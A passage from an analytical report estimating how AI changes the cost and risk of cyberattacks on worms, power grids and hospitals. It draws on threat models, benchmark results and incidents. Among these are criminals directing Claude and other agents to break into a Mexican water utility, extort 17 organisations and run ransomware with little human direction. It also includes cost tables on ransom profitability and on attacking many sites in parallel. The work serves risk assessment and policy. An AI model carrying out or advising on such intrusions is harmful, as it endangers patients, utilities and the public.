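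SaferAI's researchers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to answer. Experts who give different totals may have imagined different attacks, but those who disagree on a narrow question are more likely to be disagreeing about the same thing. Breaking the total down also shows which factor drives the risk, which a defender needs to know. The researchers accept that the factors are not independent. Their formula could include the links between factors, but the experts would have to estimate those too, and poor estimates might make the result less accurate than leaving the links out. The researchers would like to use both methods, with the direct estimates used to correct the detailed models.

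That seems like the right approach. Experts' direct estimates are no easier to verify than the formula's results, and neither method has passed a test against later records of real attacks. But if the two gave very different totals, the researchers would at least know the formula had left out something the experts considered important.

### A model with one bottleneck

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used both methods on worms that destroy or lock data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

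Halstead and Righetti tie the risk to one ability, developing what they call "elite exploits", instead of estimating a dozen stages. Such an exploit gives the attacker extensive control of a machine remotely, needs no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems. Their main evidence that this ability is the bottleneck is a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both worms.

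The leak is good evidence that some attackers had been held back by the lack of an exploit, but weaker evidence that cheap exploits would lead many kinds of people to release destructive worms. Anyone could have used the leaked exploits, yet Halstead and Righetti report that states have been behind the recent major worm attacks. They point out that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, but most of those worms did not aim to destroy data on the scale of NotPetya.

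The estimate of AI's effect uses a defined level of uplift, in which a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that work costs about $50,000. This is about 1% of the $5 million or more that Crowdfense offers for an iPhone exploit, although the two products differ and the offer also pays for secrecy.

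Halstead and Righetti then asked security experts and forecasters with strong track records to compare a world with this uplift to one in which AI stops improving. Between 17 and 21 people took part in each round. In the detailed model, the added damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the total risk directly, the median chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The estimated risk rises considerably under both methods, but the results don't independently confirm each other because the same people supplied many of the estimates for both.

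The result depends heavily on how many capable people would be willing to act. The survey put the number of individual professional hackers (OC2) at 10,000 to 100,000. If a quarter of them could develop an elite exploit, 2,500 to 25,000 people would have the skill. The expected number of attackers is 0.25 to 2.5 if one in 10,000 of those people would release a destructive worm, and 25 to 250 if one in 100 would. An exploitation benchmark provides no evidence about which fraction is closer to the truth.

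The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach the defined uplift in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They think a Mythos-level model might already reach that uplift if anyone could download the model without safeguards.

A model this simple works only where a single ability limits attackers. Halstead and Righetti say that attacks on critical infrastructure need a much wider range of skills. An attacker who uses an exploit to get into a utility still has to know how to stop its turbines. For such attacks, SaferAI's chain of stages is a better starting point, even though its estimates are less certain.

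### Setting capability thresholds

AI developers use threat models mainly to decide which abilities to test for and when to add safeguards. According to Irregular, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at this level without waiting for proof that it could automate attacks from start to finish. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" by how far attackers could use a model to cause severe harm.

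According to Irregular, Anthropic's policy has comparable thresholds for cyber abilities, but Halstead and Righetti cite a 2026 version that leaves cyber risk out. The two sources may be describing different versions.

These thresholds describe what a model can do, and no one has published a calculation of the damage that would follow from crossing them. Murray and colleagues object that developers therefore can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could instead set a limit on damage and use a quantitative model to work back to a benchmark score. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, damage would rise from the baseline of $102 million a year to $1 billion a year if each of the four factors increased by about 77%. The simulated experts already expected the number of gangs to grow by about that much at saturation. The developer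 could estimate which score would make the other three increases likely, and require stronger safeguards before a model reached it.

Someone still has to choose the limit. Halstead and Righetti note that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Their estimate for worms, $1 billion to $10 billion of added damage a year, lies between these figures, but it is an average over possible outcomes. An expected $5 billion a year could mean a 50% chance each year of a $10 billion worm or a 5% chance of a $100 billion one, and only the second would reach the scale that OpenAI tracks. A developer therefore needs the distribution of damage as well as its average.

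The amount of damage also depends on the period counted. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting thresholds should count expected costs over roughly 6 to 12 months. If a competitor will soon release an equally capable model, withholding a model mostly delays the harm, so the damage a developer can prevent by waiting depends partly on how far ahead it is.

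## What do the estimates say about power grids and other industrial systems?

An attack meant to black out a city succeeds only if the power goes out and stays out. Very few people have done this through a computer, so the human baseline for industrial attacks comes from a handful of cases, most of them carried out by states.

### What the known attacks took

The table shows three of these cases. In Triton, the attackers tampered with the controllers that shut a plant down safely when something goes wrong.

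| Attack | Target | Apparent attacker | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional electricity distributors | Russian military intelligence | About 250,000 people lost power | Within about six hours, largely by operating equipment by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Russian military intelligence | Part of Kyiv lost power | After about an hour |
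| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant | A Russian government research institute | Two automatic shutdowns, no explosion | The plant restarted |

The figure of 250,000 comes from ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* gives preparation times of about a year and a half for Ukraine and two years for Triton. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and did not investigate the attacks itself, so its figures are rough.

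The size of the teams is even less certain. US prosecutors charged six Russian officers over the two blackouts. If six people had worked full time on one of them for a year and a half, their labour would have cost $1.8 million at $100 an hour, which is more than the budget of an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale. The true cost could be higher, because prosecutors charge only the people they can identify, or lower, because the same officers ran other operations.

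All that preparation achieved very little. The Ukrainian outages lasted hours, and Triton's attackers gave themselves away when the plant shut down safely. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, gave reporters one explanation for the high cost, according to Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*. He said that until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physical attack from scratch. A substation in Washington and one in Tokyo, for example, had different equipment and communicated differently. If he is right that this has changed, attacking a second target now costs less than it used to, with or without AI.

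Attackers have recently targeted many smaller sites at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 against more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats almost half a million customers. The attacks were meant only to destroy, but Poland's prime minister said that the country had stopped them. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened at a second heating plant, and disclosed that incident in August 2026 (CERT Polska, 2026).

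In July 2026, hackers whom press reports link to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days. The government said the plant was a small generator and the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). SecurityWeek found almost no other official information about the attack. Around the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 American community water utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported that water pressure changed in some towns and officials told residents to boil their water.

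Existing groups can therefore already attack about 30 small sites in one campaign, but they have not shown that they can cause a large or lasting outage this way.

### What agents have done in industrial tests

AISI's Cooling Tower range is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck on the office-network part of the range. A month later, a newer version of the model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

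The earlier calculation, which assumes that all steps are equally hard, gives the same version a 98.4% chance of completing each step of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated office network. On Cooling Tower, its chance would have been 84%, making it about ten times as likely to fail at each step. But testers decide what counts as a step, so Cooling Tower's steps may be larger.

If each run costs $85, as assumed earlier, a 30% success rate again gives about $283 per success. The range has no defenders and the agent can make mistakes freely, but in a real plant a mistake may trip the safety systems and alert everyone on site.

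The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used AI on a more realistic target, a physical model of a water treatment plant that it runs for the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In summer 2025, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate attacks on the model, as defenders do to find gaps in their protection. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimated that this took three hours instead of "multiple weeks".

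If that means three 40-hour weeks, the labour cost per attack fell from $12,000 to $300. But PNNL didn't time people doing the same work, and the three hours exclude the time its researchers spent building the scaffold and its ready-made tools. Suppose that took 200 hours, or $20,000. Using AI would then have saved money overall only from the second attack on. This favours an attacker targeting many similar plants over one who wants a particular plant.

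PNNL's researchers also knew the plant, since they run it. Anthropic describes how, when one of Claude's prepared tools failed, the model switched to another known technique that did the same job. This was resourceful, but the obstacle was a Windows security feature, so the episode is better evidence of the model's skill with office software than of its skill with pumps and valves.

*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes the third test, in which an agent competed against more than 1,000 teams in a public contest, the Dragos OT CTF, in October 2025. The agent was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5.4 hours. It solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth, even though the researchers stopped it halfway through the 48-hour contest.

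The researchers, who all work for the agent's maker, Alias Robotics, highlight that it scored 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams up to that point. Without one very slow team, that lead shrinks to 18%. The agent's lead over the fastest human team was 3%, or about ten minutes. The agent also took every available hint, and the scores don't include the points deducted from teams for using hints. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and sometimes guided the agent.

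In most of the challenges, contestants analyzed phishing attempts, system logs, recorded industrial network traffic and malicious programs. An attacker needs some of these skills to understand what they have found in a plant, so the result suggests that this part of the work is getting cheaper. None of the challenges required contestants to keep control of a running process or work out how a change would affect a turbine.

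In a newer study, the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks on water and power facilities. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9% of attempts. The rate was 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American open-weight model. If Frenos's scoring is sound, the models attackers could download in late 2026 were much worse at planning attacks than the best commercial ones.

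Frenos found that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so a 90% score for planning does not mean a 90% chance of carrying out the plan. Finding and fixing those errors in a plan to attack a power station would take the kind of expert the attacker had hoped to avoid paying.

### The water utility near Monterrey

The most informative real case so far is a failed attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an unknown attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In January, the attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area.

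The attacker had shown no interest in OT and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the network for him, Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial systems, recognised what it was and suggested it as a target. Claude then tried many passwords on the server's login page, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the OT.

AI sped up several parts of this intrusion. Dragos estimates that Claude cut tool-writing from days or weeks to hours and identified the industrial connection within hours of the break-in, much faster than a person usually would. In SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios, this would mostly increase the number of attempts, because an intruder who came to steal records can now reach the edge of the control systems without having planned to.

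But the models added no new way of attacking OT, and an ordinary login page stopped them. Dragos's judgement that AI gives attackers no new industrial capabilities deserves some weight, because the company sells OT security and has an interest in publicising such threats. That judgement is about models from early 2026, though. GPT-6 Astra and its successor are much better at breaking into networks and might have found another way past the login.

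### What a $100 billion blackout would require

All these attacks did little damage compared with what people fear. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that causing $100 billion in economic damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for around a week. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption of the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

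The Ukrainian figures give a similar result. If 250,000 people lost power for six hours in 2015, the outage totaled 1.5 million person-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 11,000 times as much.

The estimate also implies damage of about $143 per person per day. At that rate, even smaller amounts of damage are far from anything on record.

| Damage | Equivalent blackout | Multiple of Ukraine, 2015 |
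|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 million people for a week | 110 |
| $10 billion | 10 million people for a week | 1,100 |
| $100 billion | 100 million people for a week | 11,000 |

Damage doesn't really rise in proportion like this. The fifth day without power probably costs more than the first, because food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel. Estimates for large blackouts also differ widely. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a Lloyd's of London scenario in which 93 million Americans lose power and losses reach as much as a trillion dollars. That is ten times GovAI's figure, which is for slightly fewer people. Lloyd's may have assumed a longer outage or counted more indirect losses.

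GovAI considers two ways an attacker could cause the $100 billion blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading failure and then stopping operators from restoring power. For both, van der Merwe found no single narrow technical bottleneck like the elite exploit in GovAI's study of worms. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate several capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

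Sources disagree about how many targets an attacker must disrupt. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a scenario in which disrupting just nine transformers could cause widespread outages. That may be enough to start a blackout, but a $100 billion loss requires keeping the power off for days while thousands of people try to restore it. The research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that solar panels, batteries and other small power sources greatly increase the number of targets.

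Attacking more targets doesn't always take more work. Centrii, a security company that sells risk assessments to energy companies, claims that compromising about 1,500 battery units, 5.4% of the Texas fleet, could destabilise the state's grid and cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage, according to Batteries International. If those units shared the same remote management software, one break-in might reach many of them. At GovAI's rate, that much damage would require 30 million Texans to lose power for about 3 to 15 days.

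### Could cheap agents do the coordinating?

AI agents seem well suited to attacking a hundred places at once, because one person can start a hundred copies. In the earlier illustration based on Zero Energy, breaking into one company's network cost $3,840 in the middle case, so breaking into 125 networks would cost $480,000, less than an OC3 budget of $1 million. With every correction at its unfavourable end, the total would be $3.7 million, which an OC4 attacker could still afford.

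Human supervision does not have to be expensive either. People stepped in at four to six points in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If each target needed four to six half-hour decisions, 125 targets would take 250 to 375 hours, or at most $37,500 at $100 an hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without people, but they all had the same target and none of their actions had to work in the physical world.

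If each attempt costs little, an attacker can also prepare more sites than he needs. Suppose he needs 80 sites to fail at the same time and has a 70% chance of success at each. Preparing 100 sites gives him only about a 2% chance of reaching 80, while preparing 125 gives him a 94% chance. The extra sites help this much only if the attempts succeed or fail independently, and an agent that mishandles a common type of equipment will mishandle it at every site that uses it.

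Secrecy is harder for an attacker to buy. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance each week of discovering him at any one site. If his staff break into 100 sites at an even pace over a year, he will still have access to about 62 of them at the end. If agents break into all 100 within two weeks, he will still have access to about 98 when they finish. Parallel agents therefore help him a lot, as long as each discovery loses him access to only one site.

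However, utilities warn one another. If a single discovery exposed the whole campaign, the slow attacker would have almost no chance of staying hidden for the year, and the fast attacker would have about a 13% chance of staying hidden for his two weeks. If the fast attacker had to stay hidden in all 100 networks for another month to study the equipment, his chance would fall to almost zero.

There is less evidence that AI helps with that study than with any other part of the work. An agent that knows how to get through one company's network can use much of that knowledge in the next, but each substation or power station has its own equipment, settings and safety systems. The attacker also has to know that any changes will have the intended effect. PNNL could test its attacks on a model plant, but an attacker without one has to experiment on the victim's plant. Triton's attackers in effect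 did this, and they shut the plant down twice without causing the harm they could have caused.

Software alone cannot keep the power off for a week either. In 2015, Ukrainian staff restored power by hand while their control systems were still unusable. An attacker can delay manual restoration by damaging equipment, but that again requires site-specific engineering. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) also considers a large-scale attack on a grid extremely difficult.

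Cheap agents would therefore only partly ease the constraint GovAI describes. They could replace many of the people needed to break in and keep track of a hundred intrusions. This would help most where the targets are nearly identical, as wind farms from one manufacturer might be. But the agents would not replace the power engineers a group lacks.

### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

GovAI thinks a model's ability to enable a $100 billion attack on the grid is a poor trigger for adding expensive safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks. A model that let low-skilled attackers coordinate the work such an attack requires would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, and developers should have responded to those already.

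The most capable states may be able to carry out such an attack without AI. It is unclear whether making the attack cheaper for them would change the risk, because fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. There is some evidence of this restraint. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* notes that China has gained access to American critical infrastructure, including energy systems, without causing outages. In McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, says that hackers have probably already penetrated such networks and are waiting for "a time and place of their choosing".

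The restraint weakens in a conflict. CSIS also cites reports that US Cyber Command switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Once Russia was at war with Ukraine, it did far more damage to the grid with missiles and drones than it had with cyberattacks, and a state prepared to bomb substations has less need for a cheaper way to hack them.

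Retaliation also requires knowing whom to blame. CERT Polska linked the December 2025 attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). AI could make attackers harder to identify if many groups start using the same models to write their tools. The expected cost of retaliation would then fall even if benchmark scores stayed the same.

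GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier" and thinks they may be more useful for setting thresholds. This reasoning is sound, because an attack on fewer targets needs less coordination, so more groups are close to being able to carry one out, and help from AI could make the difference for them. At the rate of damage GovAI uses, though, a $10 billion attack would still be about 1,100 times as large as the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. A developer who waited for a model to reach even this level could miss a large increase in attacks like the one on the British generator. The $1 billion threshold in California's law is lower, but still about 110 times the size of the 2015 attack.

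### Which parts of the cost the benchmarks cover

How much AI reduces the cost of an attack on the grid depends on how the work is divided between the office network and the plant. The table splits an imagined attack on one site into five parts, with illustrative hours because nobody has published real ones.

| Part of the work | Hours | What AI tests contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into and through the office network | 300 | Good evidence from cyber ranges, mostly without active defenders |
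| Exploiting known flaws | 200 | Good evidence from several benchmarks |
| Understanding the site's industrial systems | 500 | Some, from the Dragos contest and Frenos's planning test |
| Designing and testing the physical effect | 800 | Very little, mainly from Cooling Tower and PNNL's model plant |
| Coordinating with attacks on other sites | 200 | Almost none |

At $100 an hour, the whole job costs $200,000. An agent that did the first two parts for free would save $50,000, or 25%. If it also halved the time needed to understand the site, the saving would rise to 37.5%. The attacker would still spend $125,000 per site, mostly on producing the physical effect. These figures exclude the risk of retaliation, which may matter more to a state than the cost of labour.

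The saving depends on how many hours each part takes. At a small municipal utility, the first two parts may take almost no time even without AI, so AI would save little time on them. Fitzsimmons says that at some rural utilities that power military bases, one person is responsible for IT and has to defend it against foreign states.

Some attackers don't need the last three parts. When criminals locked computers at the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its own pipeline as a precaution and, according to BlueDot Impact, paid a $4.4 million ransom. An attacker who can rely on the operator to shut down pays only for the first two parts, which cost $50,000 by hand in this example. An agent might do them for a few thousand dollars, and the benchmarks cover most of the technical work in such an attack.

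## What do the estimates say about hospitals?

A criminal who wants a ransom from a hospital does not have to understand any machinery, which is the most expensive part of an attack on a power station. Doctors have to postpone treatment if they lose their records, test results and telephones. Most of the criminal's technical work is getting through an ordinary office network, and benchmarks measure that skill better than they measure industrial sabotage.

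### Why hospitals resemble the tests

According to *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, attackers usually get in through phishing emails or known flaws in widely used software. Both methods work well in hospitals because staff exchange a lot of email and old programs may go a long time without updates. Benchmarks cover known flaws but mostly leave out phishing.

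AI also adds to the patching that hospitals have to do. In November 2026, hospitals across the United States had to search their networks and medical devices for a Java flaw. An AI model had found the flaw, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026). Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) quotes John Riggi of the American Hospital Association, who called it a race to "patch before they hack". The association knew of no harm to hospital operations. But a small hospital may have no staff to spare for this work. A White House order of June 2026 told federal agencies to help rural hospitals get AI security tools, according to S&P Global (2026).

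Large organisations can be short of security staff too. In 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) had more than 130,000 employees and 70,000 devices but no chief information security officer, according to The Stack.

Most criminals can also profit from any victim that pays, so a low cost per success is more informative for hospitals than for a power grid. McGlave and colleagues found that the attacked hospitals were busier and less often rural than other hospitals. Criminals may prefer such hospitals, or these hospitals may be attacked more often because they have more employees who might open a malicious attachment.

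### Ireland, Change Healthcare and Synnovis

The table shows three of the best-documented attacks. Change Healthcare processes about 6% of American healthcare payments, and Synnovis runs blood tests for London hospitals.

| | Ireland's HSE, 2021 | Change Healthcare, 2024 | Synnovis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | An employee opened a malicious email attachment | A stolen login | Unclear |
| Time inside before the ransomware | 57 days | 9 days | Unclear |
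| Ransom | The attackers supplied a working decryption key | $22 million paid | $50 million demanded, reportedly not paid |
| Recovery | About four months | Pharmacies in two weeks, payments at 86% after ten | A few postponements still in week 16 |
| Disruption | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services | Clinics and pharmacies went unpaid | 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures postponed |

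The break-in at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) began on 18 March, when someone opened a spreadsheet from a phishing email, according to Porzio's account of PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The Conti group released its ransomware 57 days later, on 14 May. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares those 57 days with an average of 207 days to detect a breach. The HSE stopped the attack only after the attackers had revealed themselves, so the shorter time is weak evidence that it detected them quickly. An AI agent that finished the same intrusion in a day would have gained little from its speed, because nobody had stopped the slower human attackers.

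BLG's *Healthcare cyber attacks* (2022) notes that the ransomware group Conti gave Ireland's health service, the HSE, a usable decryption key. Full recovery still took four months, according to HHS, the US health department. A hospital that pays for a key could therefore still need months to recover fully.

Criminals broke into Change Healthcare by using a stolen login on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the US Senate that the decision to pay the ransom was his (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). The ransom was $22 million, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*. By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers, almost 300 times the ransom. Most of that money was early payments and loans rather than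 losses, but the total gives some idea of how many organisations depended on one company.

Nobody has published how many hours these attackers worked. If ten people had each worked eight hours a day for the nine days the attackers were inside Change Healthcare's systems, their labour would have cost $72,000 at $100 an hour, or about 0.3% of the ransom. Free labour would hardly have made that attack more attractive. AI matters more for attacks where the payoff is small or most attempts fail.

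The Qilin group attacked Synnovis on 3 June 2024. TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds* reports that the group demanded $50 million and published the stolen data after Synnovis reportedly refused or failed to pay. The postponements in the table come from NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) and cover only the two worst-affected hospital trusts.

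### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system detected a break-in and, about 40 minutes later, told staff to unplug their computers. It diverted ambulances and cancelled that day's clinic appointments, but all its hospitals were open by the evening, according to *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (Help Net Security, 2026). An extortion group said it had compromised 36,000 machines, which nobody has confirmed. In November, a small New Hampshire hospital also diverted ambulances and postponed elective care during an outage. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) describes a cyber incident as only the suspected cause.

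Later that month, a suspected ransomware attack caused worse disruption at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe. The hospital suspended radiotherapy, cancelled chemotherapy sessions and went back to pen and paper, but ruled out paying a ransom. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that investigators were examining whether the attackers had come in through an IT supplier. If they had, one break-in might have given them access to several of the supplier's customers, and the cost of access per victim would be lower than the price of a single login suggests.

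The research firm Comparitech counted 40% more ransomware attacks on healthcare in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Ransomware Attacks Against the Health Care Industry Doubled Over the Past Year*. AI, cheap stolen logins and new gangs may all have contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show how much each did.

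### One criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the first well-documented case of AI-assisted extortion against healthcare. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He chose them opportunistically from scans of systems exposed to the internet. He threatened to publish the stolen data, without locking any files, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. He used Claude at every stage, including to decide how much to demand based on the victims' financial records.

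Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. It did not publish how many hours the criminal in its case worked or how many victims paid, so estimating the labour saved requires an outside comparison. SaferAI's hypothetical gang of ten, working without AI, succeeds against about 13 small firms a year, or roughly 1,560 hours of work per success. If the criminal in Anthropic's case worked full time during his month of attacks, he spent about ten hours per victim.

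That 160-fold difference greatly overstates what AI saved. Stealing data is easier than locking a company's files and blocking their recovery, he may have prepared for months, and Anthropic reported the case because it was unusual. But even if only a tenth of the difference came from AI, one person could do the work of 16.

In July 2026, Cybernews researchers found a server that revealed an attacker's own computing costs, which are rarer data. It belonged to an affiliate of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group whose affiliates carry out attacks and share the income with the group. The affiliate gave an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro the address of a company's server and a login, and the agent carried out most of the rest of the attack. *Compromised GitLab credentials* reports token costs of $0.40 to $4 per company attacked. ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla* adds that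 this figure excludes servers, purchased logins and other costs, and that the affiliate's server held data from more than 30 companies. The victims may not have included hospitals, but Paubox reports that the group has targeted healthcare providers on three continents.

AI has since taken on more of the human's role, at least outside healthcare. The security company Sysdig described an attack in which an agent planned and carried out the whole operation without human direction (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). In another case, Russian hackers had an agent set a $500,000 ransom for an Israeli company and advise them on how to answer its counter-offer (Israel National News, *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company*).

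### An account for one ransom

The effect of cheap intrusion labour on a criminal's profit depends on his other costs. The estimate below is for an affiliate who steals a small hospital's data and threatens to publish it. It assumes that every theft succeeds and that 30% of victims pay. The 30% comes from SaferAI's ransomware baseline, and victims who face only a leak may pay less often.

The ransom is $190,000, which The Gentlemen received in a leaked negotiation that had started at $250,000, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen*. The group lets affiliates keep 90%, as Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* reports.

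| Cost | People do the intrusion | An agent does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | $439 | $439 | Average broker price, start of 2026 |
| Intrusion and theft | $6,000 | $4 | Assumed 60 hours at $100; highest reported token cost |
| Servers and storage | $200 | $200 | Assumed |
| Negotiation | $1,000 | $1,000 | Assumed 10 hours at $100 |
| **Total per victim** | **$7,639** | **$1,643** | |
| Total per paying victim | $25,463 | $5,477 | Divided by 30% |
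| The group's share | $19,000 | $19,000 | 10% of the ransom |
| Laundering | $25,650 | $25,650 | Assumed 15% of the affiliate's $171,000 |
| **Total per ransom received** | **$70,113** | **$50,127** | |

The agent cuts the labour of the intrusion by more than 99.9%, but the total cost per ransom by only 29%. The affiliate's profit rises by 17%, from about $119,900 to $139,900. Almost 90% of the remaining cost is the group's share of the ransom and the laundering fee, which no hacking benchmark measures. If an agent also handled the negotiation for free, the total cost would fall by another $3,333.

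The saving matters much more if most intrusions fail, and AI's main effect in this account is to make such unreliable attacks profitable. Suppose only one intrusion in ten succeeds and the affiliate negotiates only after a success. With people doing the work, each ransom would cost the affiliate about $269,000 to obtain, and he would lose money. With an agent, it would cost about $69,000, and he would still make more than $120,000 on each ransom.

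Refusing to pay also becomes a weaker deterrent. If every theft succeeds, the affiliate breaks even when about one victim in 19 pays if he works by hand, but only one in 88 if he uses an agent. A ban on ransom payments would need near-total compliance to make this attack unprofitable.

These results depend on cheap access. The affiliate would lose money on a $190,000 ransom, with or without AI, if he paid $113,275 for access, the average Rapid7 found for large organisations. He would need a larger ransom, which healthcare organisations sometimes pay. Connecticut Public (2023) describes a clinic that negotiated a $1.5 million demand down to $435,000.

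The account also leaves out the risk of arrest, which may be higher for attacks on hospitals because they endanger lives. It counts the attacker's own time as a cost, but a skilled criminal who did everything himself, or a novice with an AI agent, would spend only about $640 in cash per victim.

### What happens to the patients

That account omits harm to patients, such as a death or a month's delay in starting cancer treatment. The ransom reflects what the victim can pay, and a hospital's own losses are mostly lost income and repairs.

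The strongest evidence on deaths comes from McGlave and colleagues, who matched 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the same local market. They looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, so that they would not confuse the attack's effect with a change in who came to the hospital.

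Among patients already admitted when a ransomware attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%, according to the abstract of Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The final version of the paper was published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. If 3% of these patients would normally have died, which is an illustrative figure, an attack would kill about one more in every hundred. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

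The rise is an average over attacks of very different severity. The earlier draft reported larger effects in severe attacks and among Black patients. The average may not apply to younger patients, or to hospitals that have since practised working without computers.

By contrast, *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no increase in deaths during the 2017 attack, although infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day. The study counted deaths in emergency departments but not among patients already on the wards, so this result and the earlier one can both be right.

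A ransomware attack on one hospital can also disrupt its neighbours. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments next to a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose by 15%, waits grew longer and more patients left without seeing a doctor. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but estimated that attacks on about 4% of American hospitals had affected a quarter of local hospital markets.

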